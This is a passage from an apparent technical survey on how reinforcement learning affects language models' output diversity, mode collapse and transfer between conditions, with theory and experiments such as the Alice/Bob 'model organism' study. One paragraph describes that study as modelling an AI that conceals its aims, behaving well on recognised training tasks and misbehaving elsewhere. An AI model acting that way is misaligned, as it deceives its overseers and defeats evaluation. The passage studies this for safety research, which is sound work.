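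This supports using mutual information instead of entropy, but +0.39 is a moderate correlation, and some of it may come from the selection of prompts, which tended to raise both dependence and success. Even though the overall correlation is positive, some runs went the other way. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of selecting prompts on the Sokoban puzzle, the run with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (36%), and the run with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest retrieval accuracy (91%). Retrieval accuracy therefore seems more useful for watching a single run over time than for ranking finished models.

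One reason for such exceptions is that outputs can depend on a prompt in useless ways. Suppose a generator writes programs that all describe the same robot, but copies the name of the terrain into a comment at the top of each one. Each program is most probable given its own terrain, so retrieval accuracy is 100% even though the robots are identical.

The measurement also depends on which prompts are in the batch. In the agent experiments, X is everything the model has read before it reasons, including the particular puzzle. A batch from one environment shows whether the reasoning responds to the puzzle, but not whether the model would behave differently in another environment. Testing that requires a batch with prompts from both environments.

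### Diversity per input and across inputs

An older pair of measures compares the outputs directly, without using the model's probabilities. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and used a function D that scores how varied a set of texts is:

per-input diversity = average over inputs of D(the 16 outputs for that input)

across-input diversity = D(one output from each input)

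Kirk and colleagues tried three versions of the diversity measure D. The first counts distinct sequences of words, the second compares meanings using numerical representations of sentences, and the third uses a classifier to check how often the texts contradict or imply one another. On the first two, RLHF gave much lower per-input diversity than supervised fine-tuning and slightly lower across-input diversity. The third showed no meaningful difference. They took the across-input drop as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model drifts towards one style of text whatever the input.

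Per-input diversity corresponds to H(Z|X), and across-input diversity corresponds to the total, H(Z). Across-input diversity does not measure dependence by itself, because a generator that picks among four robots at random will score about as well on it as one that has a separate robot for each of four terrains.

Subtracting per-input diversity from across-input diversity does not solve this, because the entropy identity does not hold for counts of word sequences or distances between meanings. When diversity was measured by counting word sequences, the supervised model's per-input and across-input scores were similar. If the difference between them measured dependence, the model's summaries would hardly depend on the posts, which is implausible. Kirk and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that the model's per-input score was already near the maximum, so its across-input score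 could not be much higher.

Low per-input diversity in a finished model is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, since earlier training may have caused it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured per-input diversity at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. In the version that writes out its reasoning, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning, and later reinforcement learning restored about 4 percentage points. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of that original diversity.

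Some of the lost variety may be mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts how many different final answers a model gives to a question over repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning lowered this number on average, even on questions the model had not yet answered correctly. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more certain on questions it can solve, and this certainty spreading to those it cannot. This does not directly contradict the 93% figure, because the two studies count different things. Two differently worded solutions with the same final answer add to diversity of meaning, but this paper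 counts them as one answer.

### Matching the measures to the three questions

The background section treated artefacts, dependence on the condition and new conditions as separate questions. Each measure can give a clear result on one of them and a misleading result on another.

Suppose a generator writes the same sturdy robot for every terrain, and the robot crosses all of them, including a staircase absent from training. The mutual information between terrain and robot is zero, and so is the narrowness of every feature of the robot's body. These zeros correctly show that the design does not depend on the terrain, but it would be badly wrong to read them as poor performance on new terrain, because the generator's held-out score is excellent.

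Mutual information and narrowness can also fail to distinguish generators that work differently. Of the two generators in the background section, one stores robots and the other has learned a relation between ceiling and body. If each writes one fixed robot per trained terrain, both have 1 bit of mutual information, and their narrowness can be identical. Only a test under a new condition, such as a lower tunnel, distinguishes them.

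Held-out gain includes such tests, but it measures the generator. In the invented table at the start of this section, every robot ran on the terrain named in the request, so the table doesn't show how a tunnel robot does on the bumps. To find out, the developer needs a table with a row for each terrain the robots were written for and a column for each terrain they run on. The comparison row should also change to hold the best robot for each terrain from the starting model's samples, as with the Sodarace robots.

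The developer can answer the questions about artefacts and dependence with a single batch of robots generated for the trained terrains. The developer runs each robot on every terrain and calculates the probability that the model assigns to each program given each terrain input. Testing new conditions takes more planning, because the developer has to set some terrains aside before training.

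## What theory predicts

An exact formula gives the best possible policy for the training objective described in the background section. The formula treats each condition separately. It can explain why a model settles on one output per condition, but it doesn't predict how the model behaves in conditions outside the training set. That behavior depends on the parameters that conditions share.

### The best policy for each input

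Write R(x, y) for the reward of output y given input x. With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective for one input is

J(x) = average of R(x, y) over the policy's outputs − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training maximises the average of J(x) over the training inputs. The best policy for each input is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives R(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Putting that into the objective leaves

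J(x) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J(x) is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model writes a short robot and a tall robot equally often, whatever the terrain. The short one gets a reward of 1.0 in the tunnel and the tall one gets 0.9, and these rewards swap on open ground. With β = 0.05, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better robot by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The optimal policy writes the short robot 88% of the time in the tunnel and 12% of the time on open ground, so the mutual information between terrain and robot rises from 0 to about 0.47 bits, out of a possible 1.

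A strong penalty nearly removes this dependence. With β = 1, the split is only 52.5% to 47.5%, and the mutual information falls to about 0.002 bits. A β that was too large could therefore have made the Sodarace generator ignore the terrain, as its reference model did.

### Why training on one condition changes another

The objective is an average over training inputs, so it is unaffected by what the policy does on an input that never appears in training. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent result for supervised fine-tuning in a simplified model, where every output distribution is equally optimal for a situation absent from the data.

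Suppose a model had separate parameters for each input, like a table with one row per input. If training covered only some inputs, the derivative of the objective with respect to the other rows would be zero, so the updates would never change them. Performance could improve greatly on the trained inputs, but the model would neither transfer what it learned to other inputs nor lose an earlier ability on them. In a real network, any such transfer or harm therefore comes from parameters that inputs share.

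After a small update on output y for input x, with learning rate ε and advantage A, the log probability of another output y′ under another input x′ changes by about

ε × A × [∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′)]

The dot product is positive when the parameter changes that make y more likely under x also make y′ more likely under x′. It is negative when they make y′ less likely, and zero when the two share no parameters. In the tunnel, a reward for a short robot that runs might strengthen both "write valid code" and "write a low body". On the bumps, more valid code would help, but a low body might not. The tunnel reward does not control which effect is larger.

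The Sodarace model with learned codes had both terrain-specific and shared parameters. Each terrain had its own vector, which training on another terrain would not change, but one language model processed the vectors for all terrains.

The planning model shows how transfer can occur when tasks share steps. Wang, Shen and colleagues ask a language model to write a path between a start node and a target node in a network. They assume that its choice of the next node depends only on the target and the current node. If it has practised the route from A through B to D, it has therefore also learned how to get from B to D, even if that pair never appeared as a task.

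Reinforcement learning has an advantage over supervised training here because the model tries paths that are missing from the supervised data, and so practises more steps. The researchers tested this with a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 nodes, using about 20% of the connected pairs for training. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the other pairs, while further supervised training on the original paths reduced it. This is good evidence for transfer between tasks built from the same steps, but it has little bearing on transfer from shopping to mathematics, where the shared steps are much harder to identify.

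Lambert gives a reason to expect limited harm from reinforcement learning. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse version, KL(π ‖ target), which averages over the policy's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward version, KL(target ‖ π), which averages over the target's outputs. If a policy has one cluster of outputs for old knowledge and another for the new task, forward KL fits the target by pulling probability away from the old cluster, while reverse KL can move the new cluster and leave the old one in place.

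This may help explain why reinforcement learning often damages earlier abilities less than supervised training does. But the explanation assumes that the clusters can move separately. In a network they share parameters, so moving one may also move the other, whichever KL divergence is used.

### Why a model settles on one output

In the robot example, a 10% difference in reward left the worse robot with 12% of the probability. Developers often use much smaller values of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that with β = 0.001, the same difference makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In practice, the model would never produce the worse robot. Even training with perfect exploration and optimisation would lead to this policy.

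*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents collapse. It reasons that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. This prevents collapse only in a formal sense, because a probability of one in 10⁴³ is not zero but adds no variety that a user could notice.

Many tasks give every correct answer the same reward, and there the formula predicts something different. For any two outputs,

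log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

With equal rewards, the last term disappears. If the reference model wrote one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, for any β. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a systematic neglect of rare but correct answers. The neglect is relative, because training raises the probability of rare and common correct answers by the same factor.

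GX-Chen and colleagues count a 15-to-1 split as collapse, because they call a policy diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. That standard is reasonable for a drug designer who wants many candidate molecules. But the imbalance in this case came from the reference model's preferences among the right answers, which reinforcement learning kept while removing the wrong answers.

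When outputs differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower starting probability. In one of the paper's examples, an output with reward 0.75 starts with a log probability of −4.05, and an output with reward 1.0 starts at −5.95. At the optimum, they are equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward output is more likely than the other if β is below that value and less likely if β is above it.

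The 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". One of its experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. The optimum keeps the original model's odds between the two numbers, yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model writing only one number. In most, that number was 1, which the original model preferred. The formula for the optimum can't explain the runs that ended on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum never reverses a preference.

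#### Chance and feedback

Random sampling is probably part of why fine-tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives. Suppose every answer the model samples is correct and earns a reward of 1, with nothing subtracted. Each update then makes the sampled answer more likely. These updates cancel on average, because common answers get frequent small increases and rare ones get occasional large increases. In any single run, though, the probabilities still drift at random, and any change from an even split makes the split less even. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that the expected distance from an even split never shrinks under such updates when there is no KL penalty. After their model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, it eventually wrote only one path for each pair of nodes.

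This result applies to the plain policy gradient. GRPO makes no task update when every answer in a group is right, so the drift would have to happen while groups still contain mistakes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on maximising average reward itself. Let pᵢ be the probability of output i and aᵢ its advantage, the reward minus the current average. If each output has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, exact gradient ascent gives

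rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The update to each output is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common outputs get larger updates. Suppose two correct outputs, each with a reward of 1, have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 goes to outputs that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct outputs have an advantage of 0.3. Their updates are 0.12 and 0.09, so the more common output increases its lead even though both earn the same reward.

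The feedback depends on wrong outputs and weakens as they disappear. If the two correct outputs were the only ones, both advantages would be zero and the odds would not change. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the collapse inevitable.

A KL penalty also changes where training ends. It replaces each reward rᵢ with rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the output's probability under the reference model. As long as every output keeps some probability, training stops only when this adjusted reward is equal for all outputs, and solving for pᵢ gives the formula for π*. The feedback account therefore describes training without a penalty, while the closed form describes where exact training with a penalty ends. Sinha and colleagues accept that a penalty opposes the collapse. But it does so only weakly when β is small, and a real run may stop long before the penalty has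 restored the original odds.

A third explanation is that training minimises reverse KL. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes a policy "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates on one peak of the target distribution and neglects the rest. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Li and colleagues add that without a bonus for randomness, the target itself puts all its probability on the highest-reward output.

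GX-Chen and colleagues reply that mode-seeking is a property of models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve can fit only one of two peaks, but a flexible model can cover both. The spike argument also fails for ties, because if ten answers share the highest reward, the target spreads evenly over all ten. The argument can therefore explain why training favors an answer with a reward of 1.0 over one with 0.9, but not why it favors the answer 1 over the answer 2 when both earn the same reward.

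#### What the proposed remedies show

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. They choose a good output z that the reference model finds likely, and give every other good output y a reward of

R(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

Inserting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all good outputs become equally likely. In the "1 or 2" task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often.

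Sinha and colleagues instead divide each output's reward by how often that output appeared in the group. In theory this makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so two outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would have probabilities of 53% and 47% instead of 88% and 12%. They tested the method on problems with several valid answers. Over repeated attempts, models trained this way found 43.9% of the valid answers on a task about cause and effect, compared with 16.0% for GRPO, and 90.0% on a task about reconstructing three-dimensional structures, compared with 31.6% for GRPO.

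Both remedies raise the reward for good outputs that the model rarely writes. That would help whether the cause was the target, the feedback or chance, so their success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Greater variety can also reduce reward. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extended the second remedy to continuous outcomes and tested it on a navigation task with four equally high peaks of reward. GRPO put all its probability on one peak, while the paper's method put between 24% and 26% on each. But GRPO's average reward was higher, at 6.96 compared with 4.59, because sampling in proportion to reward also includes points on the slopes. A designer who needs one good robot for a fixed terrain might prefer GRPO's behaviour.

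The KL penalty involves a similar trade-off. Wang, Shen and colleagues show that with a penalty of strength λ, any next step that keeps some probability ends up with one proportional to

original probability × exp(chance that the step leads to a valid path / λ)

Suppose λ = 0.2 and one step always succeeds while the others always fail. If the original model gave the good step a probability of 10%, the trained model takes it 94% of the time. If the original probability was 0.1%, the trained model takes it only 13% of the time. The penalty preserves alternatives when the original model is competent, but limits learning when that model is poor. In the experiments, stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths and lowered training accuracy.

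### Training as a choice between existing policies

These explanations all concern outputs for a single input. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to whole policies, which gives a prediction about untrained conditions.

Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of several policies. For each prompt it picks policy i with probability wᵢ and writes what that policy would write:

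π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

The policies are fixed, and training can change only the weights. Each weight comes from an adjustable score ηᵢ through a softmax, wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ). If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training distribution, the mixture earns R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Raising ηᵢ raises wᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers each other weight wⱼ at a rate of wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on R̄, gradient ascent gives

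rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

This has the same form as the equation for single outputs. But a policy determines behaviour on every input, so changing the policy's weight affects behaviour even in conditions that never appeared in training.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results in their Proposition 2.1, assuming that the policies do not all earn the same training reward:

- **Concentration.** The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest training reward goes to zero.
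- **Amplification.** If two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

Only rewards on the training distribution enter the equation. A policy's behaviour elsewhere has no influence on whether it wins.

#### Two policies, step by step

Suppose policy 1 succeeds in the tunnel and fails on the bumps, and policy 2 does the reverse. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. Training covers only the tunnel, so r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0.

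1. The average reward is 0.5. The scores change at rates of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25.
2. After a step of size 1, the scores differ by 0.5, and the softmax gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38.
3. The average reward is now 0.62, and the rates are about 0.235 and −0.235. After another step the scores differ by 0.97 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

Success in the tunnel has risen from 50% to 73%, and success on the bumps has fallen from 50% to 27%. The drop came because the model less often uses the policy that can handle bumps, not because any policy has become less capable.

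With continuous updates, the gap g between the scores satisfies g + sinh(g) = t, where t is training time. Policy 1 reaches a weight of 90% at about t = 6.6, 99% at 54 and 99.9% at 506. The odds in its favour grow roughly in proportion to time, because a policy that the model rarely uses produces little signal. Sinha and colleagues instead describe exponential growth.

#### When a generalist is available

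A third policy that succeeds on both terrains would tie with the tunnel specialist on the training distribution, so amplification would determine their relative weights. The proof uses the quantities vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ). These change at the same rate for policies with equal rewards, so the difference c = vⱼ − vᵢ between two such policies stays constant. If policy i starts with more weight than policy j, the ratio of their weights is 1 + c/vᵢ, which grows as vᵢ shrinks.

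Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the lighter of two tied policies eventually disappears. In this idealised model it does. The rates of change of all the scores add up to zero, so their sum stays constant. As weight concentrates on the tied policies, the scores of inferior policies fall towards minus infinity, so some tied policy's score must rise towards plus infinity. Only the heaviest policy's score can do this, because the constant difference c puts an upper limit on the others. The heaviest policy therefore ends with all the weight, unless another started with exactly the same weight.

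Suppose the tunnel specialist starts at 40%, and the generalist and the bumps specialist at 30% each. By about t = 77, the tunnel specialist is at 72%, the generalist is at 27% and the bumps specialist is below 1%, so success on the bumps has dropped from 60% to 28%. Reducing it to about 10% takes roughly 25 times as much training, because almost no failures remain to drive further change.

If the generalist starts at 40% and the tunnel specialist at 30%, the same training on the same terrain leads towards success in both conditions. So the theorem predicts that training on one condition can produce either policy, depending on the starting weights, and that we can't tell which from the training score. A KL penalty on tunnel programs can't distinguish two policies that write the same tunnel programs.

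Amplification also depends on the optimisation method. Barzdukas and colleagues note that natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by the change in output probabilities rather than in parameters, keeps the ratio between tied policies constant while still removing inferior ones. This counts against the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse among equally good outcomes happens under any optimisation algorithm.

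### Two assumptions behind policy selection

The theorem holds the policies fixed, but training a real network changes them along with their weights. If ρᵢ is the probability that policy i wrote a given output, the gradient for the whole mixture is

∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ρᵢ × [∇ log wᵢ + ∇ log πᵢ(y|x)]

The first term in the brackets changes how often the model uses a policy, and the second changes what the policy does. If the policies are fixed, the mixture can never score higher than its best member. If training also changes the policies, the tunnel specialist might improve at tunnels, learn something useful for bumps, or get worse at something else. The theorem is therefore most likely to apply when a good policy for the training task already exists and the model has little left to learn. The Sodarace results partly fit these conditions, since reinforcement learning mostly matched the best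 robots among 1,024 earlier samples, but small improvements to many robots could have produced the same scores.

The other assumption is that the weights don't depend on the input. A model that can recognise the terrain might favour one policy in the tunnel and another on the bumps. To see how much this matters, split each score into a part that all terrains share and a part specific to each terrain:

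ηᵢ(x) = shared partᵢ + terrain partᵢ(x)

In the example with two specialists, training on the tunnel gives the shared part of the scores and the tunnel-specific part the same gradient. If their learning rates are also equal, each part provides half of the change. When the tunnel specialist's weight reaches 99% in the tunnel, the gap between the two specialists' scores there is about 4.6. Only the shared half of that gap, 2.3, applies on the bumps, which gives the tunnel specialist a weight of 91% there. Success on the bumps therefore falls from 50% to 9%, whereas it would fall to 1% if the whole change were shared. If the shared part provided only a tenth of the change, success on the bumps would fall to 39%. With no shared part, it would stay at 50%, as in the table with a separate row for each input.

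The same split shows why the weights must depend at least partly on the input for the model to learn conflicting terrains. If the weights were the same everywhere and training covered both terrains equally, each specialist would receive an average reward of 0.5, so neither would gain on the other and the model would stay at 50% on both.

Researchers can estimate how much of the selection is shared if they can tell which policy produced an output. They measure each policy's frequency under both conditions, before and after training under only one of them, and convert the frequencies to log odds. They then divide the change under the untrained condition by the change under the trained one. A ratio near 1 supports the theorem's assumption, and a ratio near 0 means that selection happened separately for each condition. Barzdukas and colleagues built models that allow this measurement because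 their outputs identify the active policy.

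## Experiments on models built for the purpose

The policy-selection theorem predicts which policy reinforcement learning will select if we know which policies a model contains and how often it uses each. Nobody can list the policies in an ordinary pretrained model, so several groups have built the starting model themselves to know what it could do before reinforcement learning.

### Alice and Bob

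Barzdukas and colleagues started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, and ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", above each question. The same questions appeared under both labels, so neither set was harder.

They then wrote answers for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer opens with the character's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", and a zero in the brackets means a refusal. The 375 questions, two labels and two characters gave 1,500 transcripts, which they fine-tuned Gemma to imitate.

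Each name appeared equally often with each label, so the label didn't help predict the name. The model learned to open with each name about half the time under both labels. Once a name was written, the label determined whether the model answered or refused.

The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions, all under label A. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0, whichever name the model used. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. By the end of training, the model opened with Alice's name under either label. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model opened with Bob's name under either label, and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

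The model still knew the science, since it could answer the same questions under label A, but it had learned little that was new. The original Gemma scored 65.1% on this test, so reinforcement learning under label A roughly restored the accuracy lost there during the imitation stage, and removed the accuracy that remained under label B.

The damage under B comes from the choice of name. Training rewarded "Alice" only after the label A, but the model had learned in the imitation stage to choose a name regardless of the label, and no training example under B counteracted the shift toward "Alice".

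If Alice's share goes from a half to nearly everything, accuracy under label A should about double, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. The researchers realised late that they had measured accuracy at temperature 0, which affects these numbers because the software then always picks the most probable token, even when another is almost as probable. Preliminary runs at temperature 1, which samples tokens according to their probabilities, gave the expected doubling, from 0.30 to 0.60. The zero under label B, also measured at temperature 0, means only that a correct answer was never the model's most likely output, so Bob may have kept some probability.

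### Does the result depend on the labels, the names or the refusals?

Barzdukas and colleagues changed one part of the construction at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and variation | Trained condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, as above | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0 |
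| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, wrong answers in place of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, two different datasets and no labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, language of reasoning in place of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

The 27-billion-parameter model behaved like the small ones, so a lack of capacity does not explain the effect.

In the version with wrong answers, each character gives the letter after the correct one whenever it would otherwise have refused. A model would have to know every right answer to do this perfectly and score zero. A model that gets 35% of the questions wrong will sometimes start from a wrong letter and shift to the right one. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong letters, this would happen on about 12% of questions, close to the 15% in the table.

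The version without labels used ARC-Easy for one condition and RACE-Middle, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, for the other. The model had to recognise the condition from the questions themselves. Before reinforcement learning, Alice's accuracy on ARC-Easy was 72.9% and Bob's on RACE-Middle was 34.3%, and the mixture of the two scored half as much on each set. After training on RACE-Middle, the model scored 34.3% there, the same as Bob. These scores fit selection very closely. Reinforcement learning changed how often the model used Bob's policy and apparently did not improve its reading. There may have been little to improve, though, because the published prompt template has a slot for the question but none for the passage. That might also explain why the score was so near the 25% expected from guessing.

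For the last row, the researchers removed the names and had the model reason in English or Chinese before it answered. When it reasoned in English, it answered under label A and refused under label B. When it reasoned in Chinese, it did the opposite. The researchers then trained the model under label B with a reward that ignored the language. The share of outputs with Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% under B, and from 40% to 95% under A, where no training took place.

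These figures can be used to estimate shared selection, as described in the section on theory. The log odds of using Chinese changed by 3.35 under the untrained label and 3.80 under the trained one, a ratio of about 0.9. The estimate is rough because there were only three runs and the percentages were so close to 100, but it is much closer to fully shared selection than to separate selection for each label. Training also included a KL penalty with β = 0.04, which did not prevent the change under label A.

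### Twenty policies, and a tie

A larger version used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, one for every way of choosing three labels to answer under. The policy ADF answers under A, D and F and refuses under the other three. The researchers trained the model on questions labelled A, D or F. ADF's share rose to almost 100%, accuracy under A, D and F reached about 60%, and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero.

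This is stronger evidence of shared selection than the two-policy result. Ten of the twenty policies answer under label A, and all ten earn full reward there. The model converged on the one policy that worked for all the training labels, even though it could have scored just as well by using ABC under A and DEF under D and F.

In another version, the labels were years from 2024 to 2027. Three policies answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the imitation data, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%, and a further round on 2026 raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was zero throughout.

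The result for 2027 is zero because none of the policies answers questions from that year. In the first round, the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward in training because both answer questions from 2025, but the 2026 policy also works for an additional year. The theorem predicts that the policy with the larger starting share will extend its lead. The 2025 policy led by 3 to 1 in the imitation data. After training it had 81%, which leaves at most 19% for the 2026 policy, so its lead had grown to at least 4.3 to 1. This agrees with the prediction, although it is a single comparison and assumes that the model had reproduced the 3-to-1 ratio. It is also the only comparison in these experiments between a broader policy and a narrower one that earns the same training reward.

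In the other experiments, reinforcement learning started without a policy that answers under both labels. The original Gemma did answer under both, but the imitation stage had replaced that behaviour. Once training favoured a single policy, performance under the untrained label was therefore almost certain to collapse.

The researchers were worried about a model that conceals its aims, behaving well on tasks it recognises from training and misbehaving on the rest, and they wanted a simple system with the same outward pattern. Researchers call such systems model organisms, a term used in the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. The English and Chinese mixture took several attempts at the imitation data, and Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to drop the labels, the names and the simple questions all at once.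 These difficulties are weak evidence that models do not easily end up in this state by accident.

### Selection without planted refusals

Pretraining can also give a model several ways of doing one task. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and several sets of worked solutions. The sets had recognisable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rewarding correct answers.

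The models converged on one format and largely dropped the others. In the small models, this usually happened during the first pass through the training questions. A stronger KL penalty preserved some outputs in a second format, with little loss of accuracy.

The winning format was usually, but not always, the most accurate. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and it ended with TinyGSM. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with similar shares, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model ended with OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. The theorem rules out a win for the less accurate format when policies are fixed, so training may also have changed how well each format worked.

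Here selection did not reduce accuracy on a related test. A solution format that works for school word problems also works for harder mathematics, whereas Alice's policy includes a refusal under the other label. Training on GSM8K raised the scores of all five larger models tested on MATH-500, a harder benchmark. The three whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2, which contains problems derived from the same source as MATH-500, gained about 10 percentage points, while the two without it gained 4 to 5. On recent problems from AIME, a much harder competition, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

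### How much of a context does pretraining have to include?

The MATH-500 results suggest that transfer depends on what pretraining covered, but those models also differed in other ways. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining coverage directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*.

A computer program generates each arithmetic problem from a graph of quantities, in which a few are given and the rest can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The number of operations, from 2 to 20, sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story. The same calculation can give the number of elephants in a template about zoos or the number of high schools in a template about cities. The story is the context, which can change while the mathematics stays the same.

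The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems and nothing else, so they knew how many school problems each model had been trained on. They then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 200,000 problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. Their main measure was pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds.

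Zoo problems of every difficulty made up the rest of pretraining in all the experiments below, and the rest of the reinforcement learning too.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Effect on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations | 50% | Little or no improvement |
| 1% or more, with two operations | 50% | Large improvement, up to 20 operations |
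| 1%, with two operations | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, with two operations | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

The best-known result comes from the first two rows. If pretraining contained at least 1% of the simplest school problems, reinforcement learning could build on them to teach the model to solve the hardest ones, but with 0.1% or less it could not. Half of the reinforcement learning problems in that experiment were also about schools, so the result shows that a small amount of pretraining made the school context learnable. It does not show that practice on zoo problems carried over to the school context, although Zhang, Neubig and Yue summarise it as a finding about transfer to a new context.

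The other rows test that more directly, and the results depend on which school problems the model had seen. After pretraining on data that included 1% two-operation school problems, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone barely improved performance on school problems. After pretraining with a tenth as many school problems, but of every difficulty, it helped a good deal, so the 1% figure is not a general threshold. A few long calculations about schools helped more than many short ones, presumably because the model had already learned from them how to carry out a long calculation in that setting.

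The first two rows probably differ because GRPO gives a model no training signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. The reward curves fit this explanation, since they stayed flat for the models with almost no exposure and rose for the others.

There are two reasons not to apply the percentages to larger models. First, the number of examples may matter rather than their share of the training text. The researchers tested only four levels of exposure, and 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or at least 48,000 problems at the maximum length they allowed. Second, if a model's pretraining included no school problems, the word "school" presumably never appeared in it, since the text was all arithmetic stories. Ordinary language models rarely encounter anything so unfamiliar.

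The experiment also tested whether training in one setting harms performance in the other. Performance on zoo problems remained stable when reinforcement learning used only school problems, even though the set-up resembles Alice and Bob, with the same kind of problem in two settings and training in only one.

### Knowing the parts and reaching a whole solution

If exposure matters because it produces the first few successes, a model might know every part of a task and still learn nothing from reinforcement learning. Studies of composition, in which a model must combine skills it learned separately, have tested this.

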